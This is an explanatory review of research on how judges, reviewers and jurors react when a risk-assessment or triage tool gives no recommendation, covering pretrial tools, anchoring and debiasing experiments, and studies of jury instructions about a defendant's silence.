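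A missing recommendation is also more informative than it used to be. When researchers applied both versions of the tool to the same past arrests, the 2003 version recommended 35% of people for release and the current one recommended 88%. The current version is also more accurate, which gives judges another reason to take a missing recommendation seriously.

In New York, CJA makes no recommendation if the assessment is incomplete, if the person is already in jail, or if the charge is murder, attempted murder, escape or bail jumping. It marks these reports "for information only" and gives the reason. An incomplete interview may be no evidence of whether someone will come back to court, while a murder charge is obviously important to the judge. Peterson leaves these cases out of the results, as do Goh and colleagues, so the most useful comparison for this subject is missing, though CJA presumably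 has the records to make it.

### When the tool recommends against release

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the tool rated each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6. It recommended detaining those with a score of 6, about 16% of defendants, and releasing the rest, with or without conditions. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points between scores 5 and 6. This is larger than the effect at Kentucky's cut-off, but defendants with a score of 6 had a higher risk score, no recommendation to release and a recommendation to detain, so the effects of these three differences can't be separated.

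Judges still overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. New York's judges mainly overrode recommendations to release. Goh and colleagues found that they followed these in 30% of violent felony cases, 51% of non-violent felonies and 83% of misdemeanors. When the tool recommended against release on recognizance, they complied in 96%, 89% and 75% of cases respectively. The high agreement with negative recommendations partly reflects how often these judges refuse release anyway. They refuse release on recognizance in three quarters of violent felony cases, so they would agree with most negative recommendations in those cases even if they never read one. We can't tell from the study whether judges looked at the tool at all.

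Randomised trials solve that problem. Two tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on nine factors, eight about criminal history and one about age. Each court's own rules convert the scores into a recommendation. Researchers worked out the recommendation for every defendant but showed it to the judge in only some cases, chosen at random. Among defendants for whom the tool favoured release, they could therefore compare those whose judge saw the recommendation with those whose judge did not.

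Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe the second, which covered four counties in Utah and almost 10,000 cases. The counts in the two papers imply these rates of release on recognizance:

| Trial and recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
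|---|---|---|
| Dane County, tool favoured release | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County, tool favoured cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah, tool favoured release on recognizance | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, tool did not | 15% | 16% |

Utah's results look much like Kentucky's. Judges became about 40% more likely to release defendants for whom the tool recommended release on recognizance, and no harsher towards the rest. Utah's judges also decided from written files without a hearing, which makes the setting closer to a visa office than most courts are. However, the tool still made a recommendation for the other defendants. It recommended something other than release on recognizance, which should have been at least as damaging to them as no recommendation.

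In Dane County, the release rate did fall by about eight percentage points when the judge could see that the tool favoured cash bail. Each group had roughly 340 such cases, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. If the contrast with Utah is real, different release rates without the tool may explain it. Without the tool, the Dane County judge released more than half of these people, while judges in Utah released about one in seven. That would fit the idea that Kentucky's strict judges had little room to get stricter, but two trials with different tools, procedures and judges can't establish it.

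Seeing the PSA made the Dane County judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The extra severity towards people with a negative recommendation therefore did not clearly improve public safety.

The trials also include cases where the judge did not see the PSA because of a random draw, so its absence carried no information about the defendant. The trials' comparison assumes that judges decided these cases as they would have if the tool did not exist. This is plausible, since a judge with no PSA in any form has nothing to be suspicious of, but the trials did not test it. Comparing these cases with decisions from before the trial would be a first check.

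### Judges differ, and averages hide it

An average effect near zero could mean that no judge reacts to a missing recommendation, or that some become harsher and others more lenient. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), reports how much judges vary when the tool recommends release. Fifteen percent of judges follow the recommendation less than 40% of the time, and 22% follow it more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and previous job explain part of this variation, but half of it is unexplained by anything the researchers observed.

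The most compliant judges release more than three times as many defendants as the least compliant, yet the defendants assigned to them are no more likely to reoffend. This suggests that much of the least compliant judges' severity achieves little. A missing recommendation might strongly affect judges who rely on the tool, while those who ignore its recommendations have no reason to notice. None of the studies here reports this effect for individual judges.

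Judges' use of risk tools also varies outside bail. The American Constitution Society (2018) published an analysis of two states where risk tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants but had little effect on judges' decisions, although judges again differed greatly. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that judges' use of risk assessment in sentencing varied greatly and that their attitudes towards it were divided. Albright cites ethnographic work by Angèle Christin and Dasha Pruss on the gap between how courts are supposed to use algorithms and how they use them.

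Judges can be right to depart from the tool, because they may have information it doesn't use. But Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at their own discretion. In a survey, the more accurate judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. If these findings are right, telling reviewers to "use your own judgement" when a tool makes no recommendation will help some reviewers but harm the people judged by others.

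### What courts tell judges about the score

New York's guidance covers most of what a judge needs to know about a missing recommendation. According to CJA, "consider all options" means that the court may find some people in the group suitable for release on recognizance, while others may need supervision or other conditions. The guide warns that there may be other reasons to think a particular person is more or less likely to return to court. It also shows how each score leads to a recommendation, so a judge can see how close a person came to getting one. Canada's visa officers don't get their triage rules explained in this way.

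The designers of New York's form tested a draft in focus groups with judges, and chose to display the share of people who return to court rather than the share who don't. Judges and others told them that an explicit recommendation was helpful. Focus groups can show whether judges understand and like a form, but not whether it changes whom they release. Going by the figures for violent felonies, inviting judges to consider all options does not by itself lead them to choose the lenient one very often.

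All the judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues had learned how the scoring system worked. They still overrode it often and mostly for the worse, but the study had no untrained judges to compare them with, so we can't tell whether the training helped. The evidence from New York has no comparison group either, because every judge there gets the same form.

Goh and colleagues recommend training judges in the science behind the tool, with regular follow-up, mainly so that they more often follow its recommendations to release people. That could be a good idea, since about 90% of the people the tool recommends for release attend every court date. But teaching judges to trust the tool's recommendations is different from teaching them to draw nothing from a missing one, and might even work against it. A judge who trusts the recommendations more has a reason to worry more about anyone who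 lacks one. The training would need to cover both lessons, for instance by telling judges that most people in the middle category also come back to court.

Research on how courts present risk information is also at an early stage. *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* says its authors knew of no earlier study of whether how pretrial results are presented affects the release recommendation.

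Courts could test their guidance with randomized trials, which they have already used to test the tools. A2J Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* describes a trial in which researchers worked with a court that was trying to improve its pretrial system and randomly assigned which hearings had a risk report. A court could randomize the wording of the reports in the same way. Some reports in the middle category might show only the score, and others might add that the missing recommendation is no reason to set bail. If a third group of judges saw no report, the court would also learn whether the missing recommendation had been making judges harsher.

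## Can warnings or lessons weaken an anchor?

Research on anchoring gives little reason to expect that a warning alone will stop reviewers from reading meaning into silence. Asking people to argue against an anchor has worked better, and so has training with practice and feedback. But almost all of this research uses anchors that people can see, usually numbers, rather than blanks.

### Can a blank be an anchor?

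In a standard anchoring experiment, researchers give people a blank when they want them to have no anchor. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, had 116 students draw a slip of paper from a bag, as if on a quiz show. Some slips had the number 1,930 on them, and others let the student skip the round and write "none" instead of a number. Everyone then guessed how many countries belonged to the United Nations. Among students who knew little about the subject, those who drew 1,930 guessed higher than those who wrote "none", even if the students who drew the number had compared it only with the number of doctors in the local phone book.

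A number also has this effect only if people give it some attention. In a second study, 549 students received an ID number of about 1,930 and then estimated how many doctors the phone book listed. The effect was largest when they had to compare the ID with the number of doctors, and it was not significant when they only checked that the ID had four digits. An officer who glances past an empty spreadsheet cell may give it even less attention than those students gave the ID.

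Approving or refusing an application is also a choice, not an estimate. Brewer and colleagues (2007) knew of few studies of whether irrelevant numbers affect choices, so it is unclear how well the usual anchoring findings apply to yes-or-no decisions, even when there is a number.

A blank could still lead to anchoring indirectly. The reviewer might fill it with a provisional answer such as "probably weak", or have the previous case's score in mind. The software might also start every file as "not recommended", including files no model has examined.

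### Two accounts of anchoring, applied to silence

In the older account, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974, people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* describes people adjusting until they reach an estimate that seems plausible. Suppose any mark from 50 to 70 out of 100 would seem reasonable to a reviewer for a certain grant application. The reviewer will stop near 50 if they start from 30, and near 70 if they start from 90.

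In the other account, people test whether the anchor could be the right answer, and in doing so they recall facts that fit it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) call this selective accessibility in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks may think of Mercedes and BMW. Those expensive cars are still the easiest to recall when the person then estimates the average price.

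Neither account was designed for silence, but both can be extended to it.

| Situation | If people adjust too little | If people recall facts that fit the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gives no verdict | No effect, unless the reviewer starts from a guess such as "probably weak" | No effect, unless the reviewer asks "what is wrong with this one?" |
| The tool scores neighbouring cases | A blank case gets a higher mark after a neighbour with 90 than after one with 30 | The mark rises if the reviewer looks for similarities to a strong neighbour, and falls if the reviewer looks for differences |
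| "Not recommended" is the default | The reviewer starts from refusal and stays there if it seems plausible | The reviewer tests whether refusal is right and mainly notices faults |

The accounts differ most in the middle row. When some headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp, people became less willing to share the unstamped ones, so their judgements moved away from the endorsed neighbours. Simple adjustment from a neighbour's mark would move them closer. Psychologists call a move away from a comparison a contrast effect. Brewer and Chapman (2003) tested whether selective accessibility could explain such effects.

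Both accounts predict that a "not recommended" default will make reviewers harsher, but they suggest different remedies. An organisation should change the default if the problem is the starting point, but make reviewers look for the application's merits if the problem is what comes to mind.

Psychologists still disagree about which account is right. Simmons and colleagues (2010) regard the two as complementary. They found that people do try to adjust away from anchors that someone else supplies, but that this is hard to detect when people don't know which way to adjust. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, consider selective accessibility already refuted and also reject the current version of the adjustment account. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which reports a preregistered study of 1,968 people, favours adjustment over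 selective accessibility. Because the theory is unsettled, even a remedy that fits one of the accounts well needs direct evidence that it works.

### Warnings and prizes

The best-known test of warnings is another experiment by Wilson and colleagues, with 408 students. Most received an ID number as before, compared it with the number of doctors in the phone book and then estimated the number of doctors. Students who received no number gave an average estimate of 219. Before making the comparison, three groups read that a large number in their heads would raise their answers and that they should be careful to avoid this. Their average estimates were 487, 501 and 539, all more than double the average for students with no number.

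The warnings may have done some good. Another group, which gave its estimates before reading any warning, averaged 745. By these raw averages, a correct warning removed about 45% of the anchor's effect. But Wilson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two anchored groups, and a few very high guesses can shift such averages a lot. When the group that averaged 745 read the warning and could revise its estimates, it lowered them significantly, but not by enough.

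Students also responded to a false warning. One group read that large numbers make people's answers too low. Its average answer was 641, significantly higher than the average of the three correctly warned groups combined. Students apparently corrected in whatever direction the warning implied. A trainer who tells reviewers that blanks make people too harsh may therefore make them more lenient, whether or not they were too harsh before. That would be a mistake with reviewers who already give blanks too little weight.

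The warnings convinced students that anchors affect other people, but did not change how much they thought the anchor had affected their own estimates. Those who said it had no effect on them still gave an average estimate of 365, well above 219. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two for the most accurate answer. The prize didn't measurably weaken the anchor, but it made students think they were less influenced than others. An officer who badly wants to be fair could become similarly overconfident.

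Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich reported a more hopeful result in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005). They distinguished anchors that someone supplies from anchors that people generate themselves. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from the freezing point of water and work downwards. They found that warnings and financial incentives influenced answers when people had generated the anchor, but not when the researchers had supplied it. They tested warnings on 48 people at a Boston-area train station, who answered six questions with each kind of anchor.

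This distinction matters for silence because the reviewer, not the tool, supplies the "probably weak". If warnings worked on self-generated anchors, they might work on a reviewer's first impression of a blank. The comparison isn't perfect, since people know that vodka doesn't freeze at the same temperature as water, but a reviewer doesn't know that "probably weak" is wrong.

The result has not replicated in larger studies. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the test with groups of 207, 195 and 197 people. The warning slightly increased adjustment in one group, decreased it in another and made no difference in the third. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three replications with 657 people in total and found no evidence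 that warnings changed either kind of anchoring. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one more failed replication.

Smith and Norris's warning used a story about an estate agent to explain anchoring, then told people not to anchor too much on the first information that came to mind and to adjust their answers. It didn't include a method for doing this. Canada's instruction to officers not to let the triage result influence them has the same weakness.

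Broader summaries of the research show more support for debiasing. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds a large average effect, with estimates about 0.8 standard deviations apart after high and low anchors. The effect was smaller or absent in studies with incentives or some form of debiasing. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, debiasing also reduced anchoring, but incentives did little. These results can be consistent with the failed replications, because "debiasing" can involve much more than a warning.

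Both summaries also find that anchoring is weaker when the number carries less information about the answer, such as when people know it is random. This is mildly encouraging for teaching reviewers that a blank means nothing, as long as that is true and they believe it. If a coin toss decides which files go unmarked, a department could tell reviewers so. Officers who know that the tool approves sound applications and leaves others for them would be harder to persuade that a blank means nothing.

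### Arguing against the anchor

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested a remedy called considering the opposite on 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel, asked whether it was worth repairing and mentioned a guess at its value, either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Each expert said whether the guess was too high or too low and then estimated the car's value. Before half of them gave their estimates, the experimenter said that a friend thought the guess was wrong and asked for arguments against it.

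| | After hearing 5,000 marks | After hearing 2,800 marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further question | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Asked what argued against the guess | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

The question reduced the gap by two thirds, even though it didn't mention bias and the experts gave only one to three arguments on average. The evidence is limited because each of the four groups had 15 people and the reduction barely met the usual standard for statistical significance. Mentioning a friend's doubts may also have made it easier for the experts to disagree with the customer. Mussweiler and colleagues consider that unlikely, partly because the question also raised estimates after the low guess, when a higher value would hardly have offended the customer.

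Their second experiment shows a drawback. In it, 31 students estimated the chance that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be the opposition's candidate. They first compared each chance with 20% or 80%, which they believed came from a random draw. Those who listed reasons why the event would happen gave higher estimates, and those who listed reasons why it wouldn't gave lower ones, whichever anchor they had seen. The gap between estimates made after the high and low anchors did not change significantly.

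Listing reasons therefore shifts a judgement whether or not an anchor has distorted it. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can spoil an accurate judgement if people use it to correct for an influence that isn't there. For example, asking reviewers to list the merits of every unmarked grant application could help a reviewer who rejects too many of them. But a reviewer who already gives the missing marks the right weight might begin to approve unsound applications.

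A blank also has no obvious opposite. The mechanics knew they were arguing against 5,000 marks, but a reviewer must first decide what the blank suggests. An organisation could avoid this choice by asking reviewers for one reason to approve and one to refuse. Mussweiler and colleagues didn't test that version, but unlike a warning, it would at least make reviewers look for both kinds of evidence.

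### A single training session

Training can combine warnings with practice. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a single session in which people either played a computer game or watched a video. The first of their two experiments covered three biases:

- bias blind spot, the belief that one is less biased than other people
- confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes
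- the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behaviour by their character and neglecting their circumstances

The second covered anchoring, representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and social projection (assuming others think as one does).

*Debiasing Decisions* reports that games that gave players practice and personal feedback reduced bias more than videos did. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. The benefit extended to kinds of problem that the training had not covered, but these problems still tested the biases that people had just learned about. The figures are for bias overall, not for anchoring alone.

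As the title of *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* indicates, a person's score on one anchoring test is a poor guide to their score on the next. A training study can still compare the averages of large groups, but a department couldn't use a short quiz to certify that a particular officer no longer anchors.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether such training affects decisions when people don't know they are being tested. Their game warned players about confirmation bias, taught them which way it pushes judgements, and gave them feedback and coaching. The players were 290 graduate students in three professional programs, who also had to solve a business case in one of their courses. The training schedule determined whether they played the game before or after the case, and nobody told them the two were connected.

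The case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, asks whether a racing team should compete. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* explains that the story and the prize money favour racing, but the data show that the engine will almost certainly fail. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were 29% less likely than untrained ones to choose to race. The students' written answers suggest that the trained group chose racing less often because they were less inclined to look only for evidence for it.

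PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* takes this as evidence that training doesn't make people overcorrect, but notes that it comes from a single field experiment. The evidence is weak because withdrawing was the right answer for everybody, so students would also have done better if the game had merely made them more cautious. A second case in which the team should race would have shown whether the game improved their judgement or only made them more cautious. Reviewers of unmarked files need the same kind of check, since some files deserve approval and others don't.

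The training transferred from a game to a realistic case, but the bias was the same in both. To prevent misreadings of silence, it would have to transfer from one error to another, which neither training study tested. Of the six biases taught in these studies, confirmation bias is probably the closest to the visa officer's problem, because an officer who thinks a blank means trouble may read the file for signs of it. The game might help with that, but it is less likely to help a radiologist who has no suspicion and just moves on to the next scan.

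### More time with an AI's answer

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied anchoring on the answers of an AI and tried to weaken it by giving people more time. They begin with a version of Bayes' rule for a choice between two answers, such as sound and unsound:

final odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (starting odds)^γ

The evidence ratio and the AI ratio are the likelihood ratios the reviewer perceives for the file and for the AI's output. For a perfectly rational reviewer, all three exponents are 1. A reviewer who anchors on the AI has a β above 1, which gives the AI's output too much weight.

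Rastogi and colleagues built the formula for AI predictions, but it can also be applied to silence. If a reviewer thinks silence is equally likely for sound and unsound applications, the AI ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Anchoring of this kind can therefore exaggerate a meaning the reviewer already sees in silence, but it cannot create one. With the invented endorsing tool, whose silence has a ratio of 4.5, a rational reviewer puts the chance of a fault at 33%. If β is 2 and the other exponents stay at 1, the reviewer's estimate rises to 69%. A lesson about what silence means would correct the ratio but might leave β unchanged.

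The researchers then ran two experiments with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, people with more time were better at departing from the AI's prediction when they needed to. In the second, people got more time when the AI's confidence was lower. Their overall performance was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time, but when they also saw an explanation based on the AI's confidence, they were better at resisting wrong, low-confidence predictions.

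In the set-up that Rastogi and colleagues describe, people see the AI's output along with the facts of each case, so the result is about resisting an answer, not interpreting silence. It is somewhat relevant to selective prediction, because a tool that abstains when unsure leaves people with the same low-confidence cases. Extra time for those cases seems sensible, but it could backfire if an officer takes the missing answer as a hint of trouble and spends the extra time looking for it.

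More time doesn't weaken every anchor. Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In one of them, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing numbers that were twice or half the true length. High anchors led to estimates about 1,630 km longer than low anchors did when people had a time limit, and about 1,510 km longer when they didn't. The difference between these two gaps was not significant. However, people with the limit answered faster but did not report feeling more hurried, which weakens the test. In two of the other studies, the anchors themselves had little or no effect, so extra time had little to reduce.

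The type of task may explain the conflict. Nobody can work out the length of the Volga by thinking for another two minutes, but someone who spends two more minutes on the facts of a case may find that the AI is wrong. Extra time could therefore help a visa officer who spends it on the whole file.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured anchoring on AI advice in pathology, with and without time pressure. Participants made an estimate, saw the AI's advice and then estimated again. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. At that weight, someone who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would move to about 30%. Moving halfway isn't necessarily a mistake, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either one.

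This measure can't be used when the AI is silent, because it divides the change in a person's estimate by the distance between their first estimate and the AI's. Researchers would instead have to compare how far people's estimates move after the AI leaves a blank with how far they move on a second reading when no AI is involved.

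## Do jurors obey an instruction to draw nothing from a defendant's silence?

Mostly not, judging by mock trials. In one experiment the instruction made no difference to verdicts, and in another it led to more convictions.

American judges have for decades told jurors to draw nothing from a defendant's silence. This instruction is the closest precedent outside AI for telling officers that a missing approval is no reason to refuse. The silence comes from a person rather than a tool, but it resembles non-endorsement. Jurors expect an innocent person to deny the charge, so a missing denial looks like evidence against the defendant.

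### A shield or a red flag

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the state cannot force defendants to testify against themselves. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from commenting on a defendant's silence and judges from telling jurors that it is evidence of guilt. In *Carter v. Kentucky* (1981), the Court ruled that if a defendant asks, the judge must tell the jury to draw no inference from the silence.

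Some defendants would rather the judge did not mention their silence. In *Lakeside v. Oregon* (1978), a prisoner was on trial for failing to return from an overnight pass. A psychiatrist and three other people testified for the defence, but the prisoner did not. His lawyer asked the judge to leave the instruction out, because it would be "like waving a red flag in front of the jury". After hearing four defence witnesses, the jurors might not have noticed that the prisoner hadn't testified. The judge gave the instruction anyway, and the Supreme Court allowed it. The majority thought the lawyer's argument depended on two doubtful assumptions: that the jurors had not noticed the silence, and that they would do the opposite of what the judge told them.

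Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, replied that jurors can try faithfully to obey and still fail. If they have not noticed the silence, an instruction to ignore it is "like telling them not to think of a white bear".

The same dispute could arise in a visa office. Canada's work-permit officers would learn nothing from a lesson about missing approvals that they haven't already seen on their spreadsheet. But visitor-visa officers don't see the triage result, and the lesson could prompt some of them to work out for the first time which of their files lack an approval.

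### What silence costs

In *The Silence Penalty*, Bellin (2018) recruited 400 people online to judge a man accused of breaking into a store and stealing jewelry. In every version, a witness testified that he and the defendant had been watching a baseball game at the time. When the defendant also testified, adding no new facts, 62% of the mock jurors voted to convict, compared with 76% when he stayed silent. All the jurors read that a defendant does not have to testify, but they were not instructed to disregard his silence. Each version had just under 100 jurors, so the true increase could be from about 1 to 27 percentage points.

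Staying silent hurt defendants about as much as having a criminal record. When the defendant testified and the jurors learned of an earlier conviction for robbery or fraud, 78% of them voted guilty.

Earlier experiments had found that jurors react when a defendant seems to be withholding evidence. In *Effects of Withheld Evidence on Juridic Decisions*, Shaffer, Sadowski and Hendrick (1978) gave 120 students a booklet of trial testimony and varied the defendant's answer to the prosecutor's last question. The more obviously the defendant was withholding evidence, the more readily students judged him guilty. In the most obvious case, he refused to answer and cited the Fifth Amendment.

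Shaffer and Case (1982), in *On the decision to testify in one's own behalf*, then tested whether jurors would be more lenient toward a defendant who declined to testify than toward one who dodged a single question. They put 360 students into six-person juries to try a robbery case in which a storekeeper and his granddaughter died. Jurors were equally harsh on both. Among the juries that reached a verdict, two thirds convicted either kind of defendant, while none convicted one who answered every question.

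Those juries penalized silent defendants despite an instruction not to hold the use of the Fifth Amendment against them. But every jury with a silent defendant heard the instruction, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would have been larger without it. Likewise, the quiz for clinicians on what a deferral means was compulsory, so there is no way to tell how they would have read deferrals without it.

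People also seem to make little distinction between a formal refusal to speak and plain silence. *New research uncovers 'Miranda penalty'* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 256 students imagined they were police officers. They judged 47.3% of suspects guilty when the suspect talked and denied the crime, 58.2% when the suspect invoked the right to silence, and 62.1% when the suspect simply said nothing. The last two figures did not differ significantly. If people treat software in the same way, a message saying "no view" may not do much more than an unexplained blank to stop them from drawing conclusions. The students also said they would spend more hours investigating the silent suspects.

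Evidence from real trials is harder to interpret, because defendants choose whether to testify. An analysis by Givelber and Farrell (cited in Malik, Golding and Lippert, 2018, *The impact of a defendant not testifying in a child sexual assault case*) found that real juries acquitted more often when the defendant testified, but that having any defence witness mattered more. Some of the apparent penalty for silence may therefore be due to the defence presenting little evidence.

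Jurors' own accounts, though, suggest the penalty for silence is real. Bellin quotes a juror from the murder trial of Adnan Syed, the subject of the podcast *Serial*, who said that Syed's failure to testify "was huge". The same juror knew the rule, and acknowledged years later that it was not the defendant's job to persuade the jury, but had still been "blown away" by the silence.

### Jurors with and without the instruction

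Malik and colleagues' own experiment included the three conditions that a fair test needs: a defendant who testifies, a silent defendant with no instruction to the jury, and a silent defendant with one. The 311 mock jurors, recruited online, read about a man accused of raping a six-year-old neighbour. In the version with the instruction, the judge explained that the defendant had every right not to testify, that his silence had nothing to do with guilt and that the jury should not consider it.

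The instruction had no significant effect on verdicts. Malik and colleagues therefore combined the two silent groups, and found that the odds of a guilty vote were about half as high when the defendant testified. Part of that difference may be legitimate, because the defendant who testified denied any sexual contact, while in the silent versions a co-worker testified instead and could vouch only for his character.

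The instruction did make jurors less angry with the defendant. Malik and colleagues argue that silence leads to guilty verdicts by making jurors angry, so less anger should have meant fewer convictions. Perhaps the drop in anger was too small to matter. Jurors also rated their anger after giving their verdict, so some may have been angry because they had just decided that the defendant was guilty.

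A modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. If the groups were equal in size, about 100 people read the instruction and about 100 did not. A comparison of that size would usually miss the effect of an instruction that halved a 14-point penalty like the one Bellin found.

More worryingly, Zdrok (2003) found in a doctoral dissertation, *The effect of judicial instructions on jury consideration of defendant's refusal to testify*, that jurors convicted more often when they were instructed to disregard the defendant's silence. The 179 participants had been called for jury service in Philadelphia and Delaware but not used. They watched a two-hour version of a real trial, edited to vary the strength of the judge's instruction.

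Zdrok had predicted this from two lines of psychological research. When people try to suppress a thought, it often keeps returning, and people who feel someone is restricting their freedom to decide may resist, which psychologists call reactance. But convictions did not rise steadily with the strength of the instruction, as either explanation would imply. With only about 60 people per version, some of the pattern could be chance. Still, the participants were real members of jury panels watching a long trial, which is much closer to a courtroom than reading a summary online.

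Bellin cites another experiment as evidence that the instruction is ineffective. Juries that heard the instruction were "no more likely to convict" than juries that heard nothing about the privilege. As worded, though, the finding mainly suggests that the instruction doesn't backfire, since it leaves open whether the instructed juries convicted less often.

So the instruction probably helps little, and the evidence that it does harm is too thin to rely on. Some defence lawyers choose not to ask for it because it draws attention to the silence.

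### Telling people to disregard what they know

Instructions to disregard other kinds of information have a similar record. The best-known example of such an instruction backfiring is from the University of Chicago Jury Project in the 1950s. Mock juries awarded an average of $33,000 in damages when nobody mentioned that the defendant had insurance and $37,000 when somebody did. When the judge told them to disregard the insurance, the average was $46,000. Tanford (1990) uses this result in *The Law and Psychology of Jury Instructions* to criticise the Supreme Court's faith in instructions.

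Sometimes jurors must use a fact for one purpose but not another. When a defendant with a criminal record testifies, the judge tells jurors to consider the record only in deciding whether the defendant is truthful. If they obeyed, a conviction for perjury or fraud would hurt the defendant most, because those crimes involve lying. But in a 1985 experiment by Wissler and Saks, described by Bellin, 70% of mock jurors convicted an alleged murderer who had an earlier murder conviction, compared with 50% when the earlier conviction was for perjury. In Bellin's own experiment, 82% convicted an alleged burglar after learning of a robbery conviction and 73% after learning of a fraud conviction. Neither gap is conclusive alone, since Wissler and Saks had only 20 people per version, but other researchers have found the same pattern.

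Jurors sometimes set aside information that a judge tells them to ignore. In a London experiment from the early 1970s, one defendant in a rape trial let slip that the other had an earlier rape conviction, and the judge told the jurors to disregard it. These jurors convicted at about the same rate as jurors who had not heard the remark. Bellin suspects that they didn't believe it, because each defendant stood to gain by blaming the other. If so, the judge's instruction may have had little effect.

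Broader reviews support a cautious version of Tanford's criticism. Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and listed inadmissible evidence among the factors that consistently affect decisions. In a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, Steblay and colleagues (2006) found that inadmissible evidence influenced verdicts and that an instruction to disregard it did not reliably remove the influence. However, jurors seemed more likely to comply when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

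Professional experience does not fully solve the problem either. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave sitting judges hypothetical cases containing information they were legally required to ignore. The judges had trouble ignoring settlement demands, privileged conversations between a lawyer and a client, and an alleged rape victim's sexual history, even when they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. But they were able to ignore a confession that police had obtained by violating the right to a lawyer, and to ignore what a search had found when deciding whether police had good enough grounds to conduct it.

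The search case may have been easier because the judges could ask what the officer knew before opening the car, and the answer doesn't depend on what was inside. A visa officer told to "ignore the missing approval" has no such question to answer. An instruction to ask whether the file would have met the requirements before the office had the tool might be easier to follow, though these experiments did not test it.

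### What a reason could add

A judge can ask jurors to disregard a fact because it is uninformative or because using it would be unfair. The second request is harder to follow, particularly for a juror who is afraid of freeing a guilty person, because unlike the first, it gives jurors no grounds to change their minds about the fact. They have to ignore it while still believing that it is informative.

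The standard instruction on silence relies heavily on the second reason. Jurors hear that the defendant has a right not to testify and that they may infer nothing from silence, but not why an innocent person might use that right. The U.S. Supreme Court listed several reasons in a footnote to *Carter*: nervousness, fear that the prosecutor will bring up old convictions, and reluctance to incriminate someone the defendant loves or fears. A juror who heard that list might find the silence less suspicious and so have less to suppress.

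The most common reason for a defendant's silence may be fear that jurors will learn of a criminal record. Blume (2008), in *The Dilemma of the Criminal Defendant with a Prior Record*, studied people who were convicted and later cleared by DNA evidence. Of those with criminal records, 91% had not testified at their trials. Their lawyers most often gave this fear as the reason, according to Roberts (2016), in *Reclaiming the Importance of the Defendant's Testimony*. A judge could not explain this to the jury without revealing the record.

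Malik and colleagues suggest that judges appeal to empathy instead, by asking jurors to imagine themselves in the defendant's place, but they did not test this.

### Is a tool like a defendant?

A defendant knows what happened, has a stake in the verdict and chooses whether to speak. Jurors who find silence suspicious are reasoning much like a buyer who assumes that whatever a salesman leaves out must be bad. An AI tool that leaves a file blank has no secret to protect, so people may find it easier to accept that its silence is innocent. If so, reviewers will be less stubborn than the jury experiments suggest.

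However, a defendant's silence may be weaker evidence than jurors think. In his *Lakeside* dissent, Stevens wrote that most people who remain silent in the face of a serious accusation are probably guilty. He also wrote that most people charged with a crime are guilty. If so, most silent defendants would be guilty even if innocent defendants stayed silent just as often. Silence is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty defendants stay silent more often than innocent ones. By Bellin's figures, about half of all defendants decline to testify, as did around 40% of the people later cleared by DNA evidence. If half of guilty defendants stay silent too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.25, and a juror who was 80% sure of guilt should become 83% sure.

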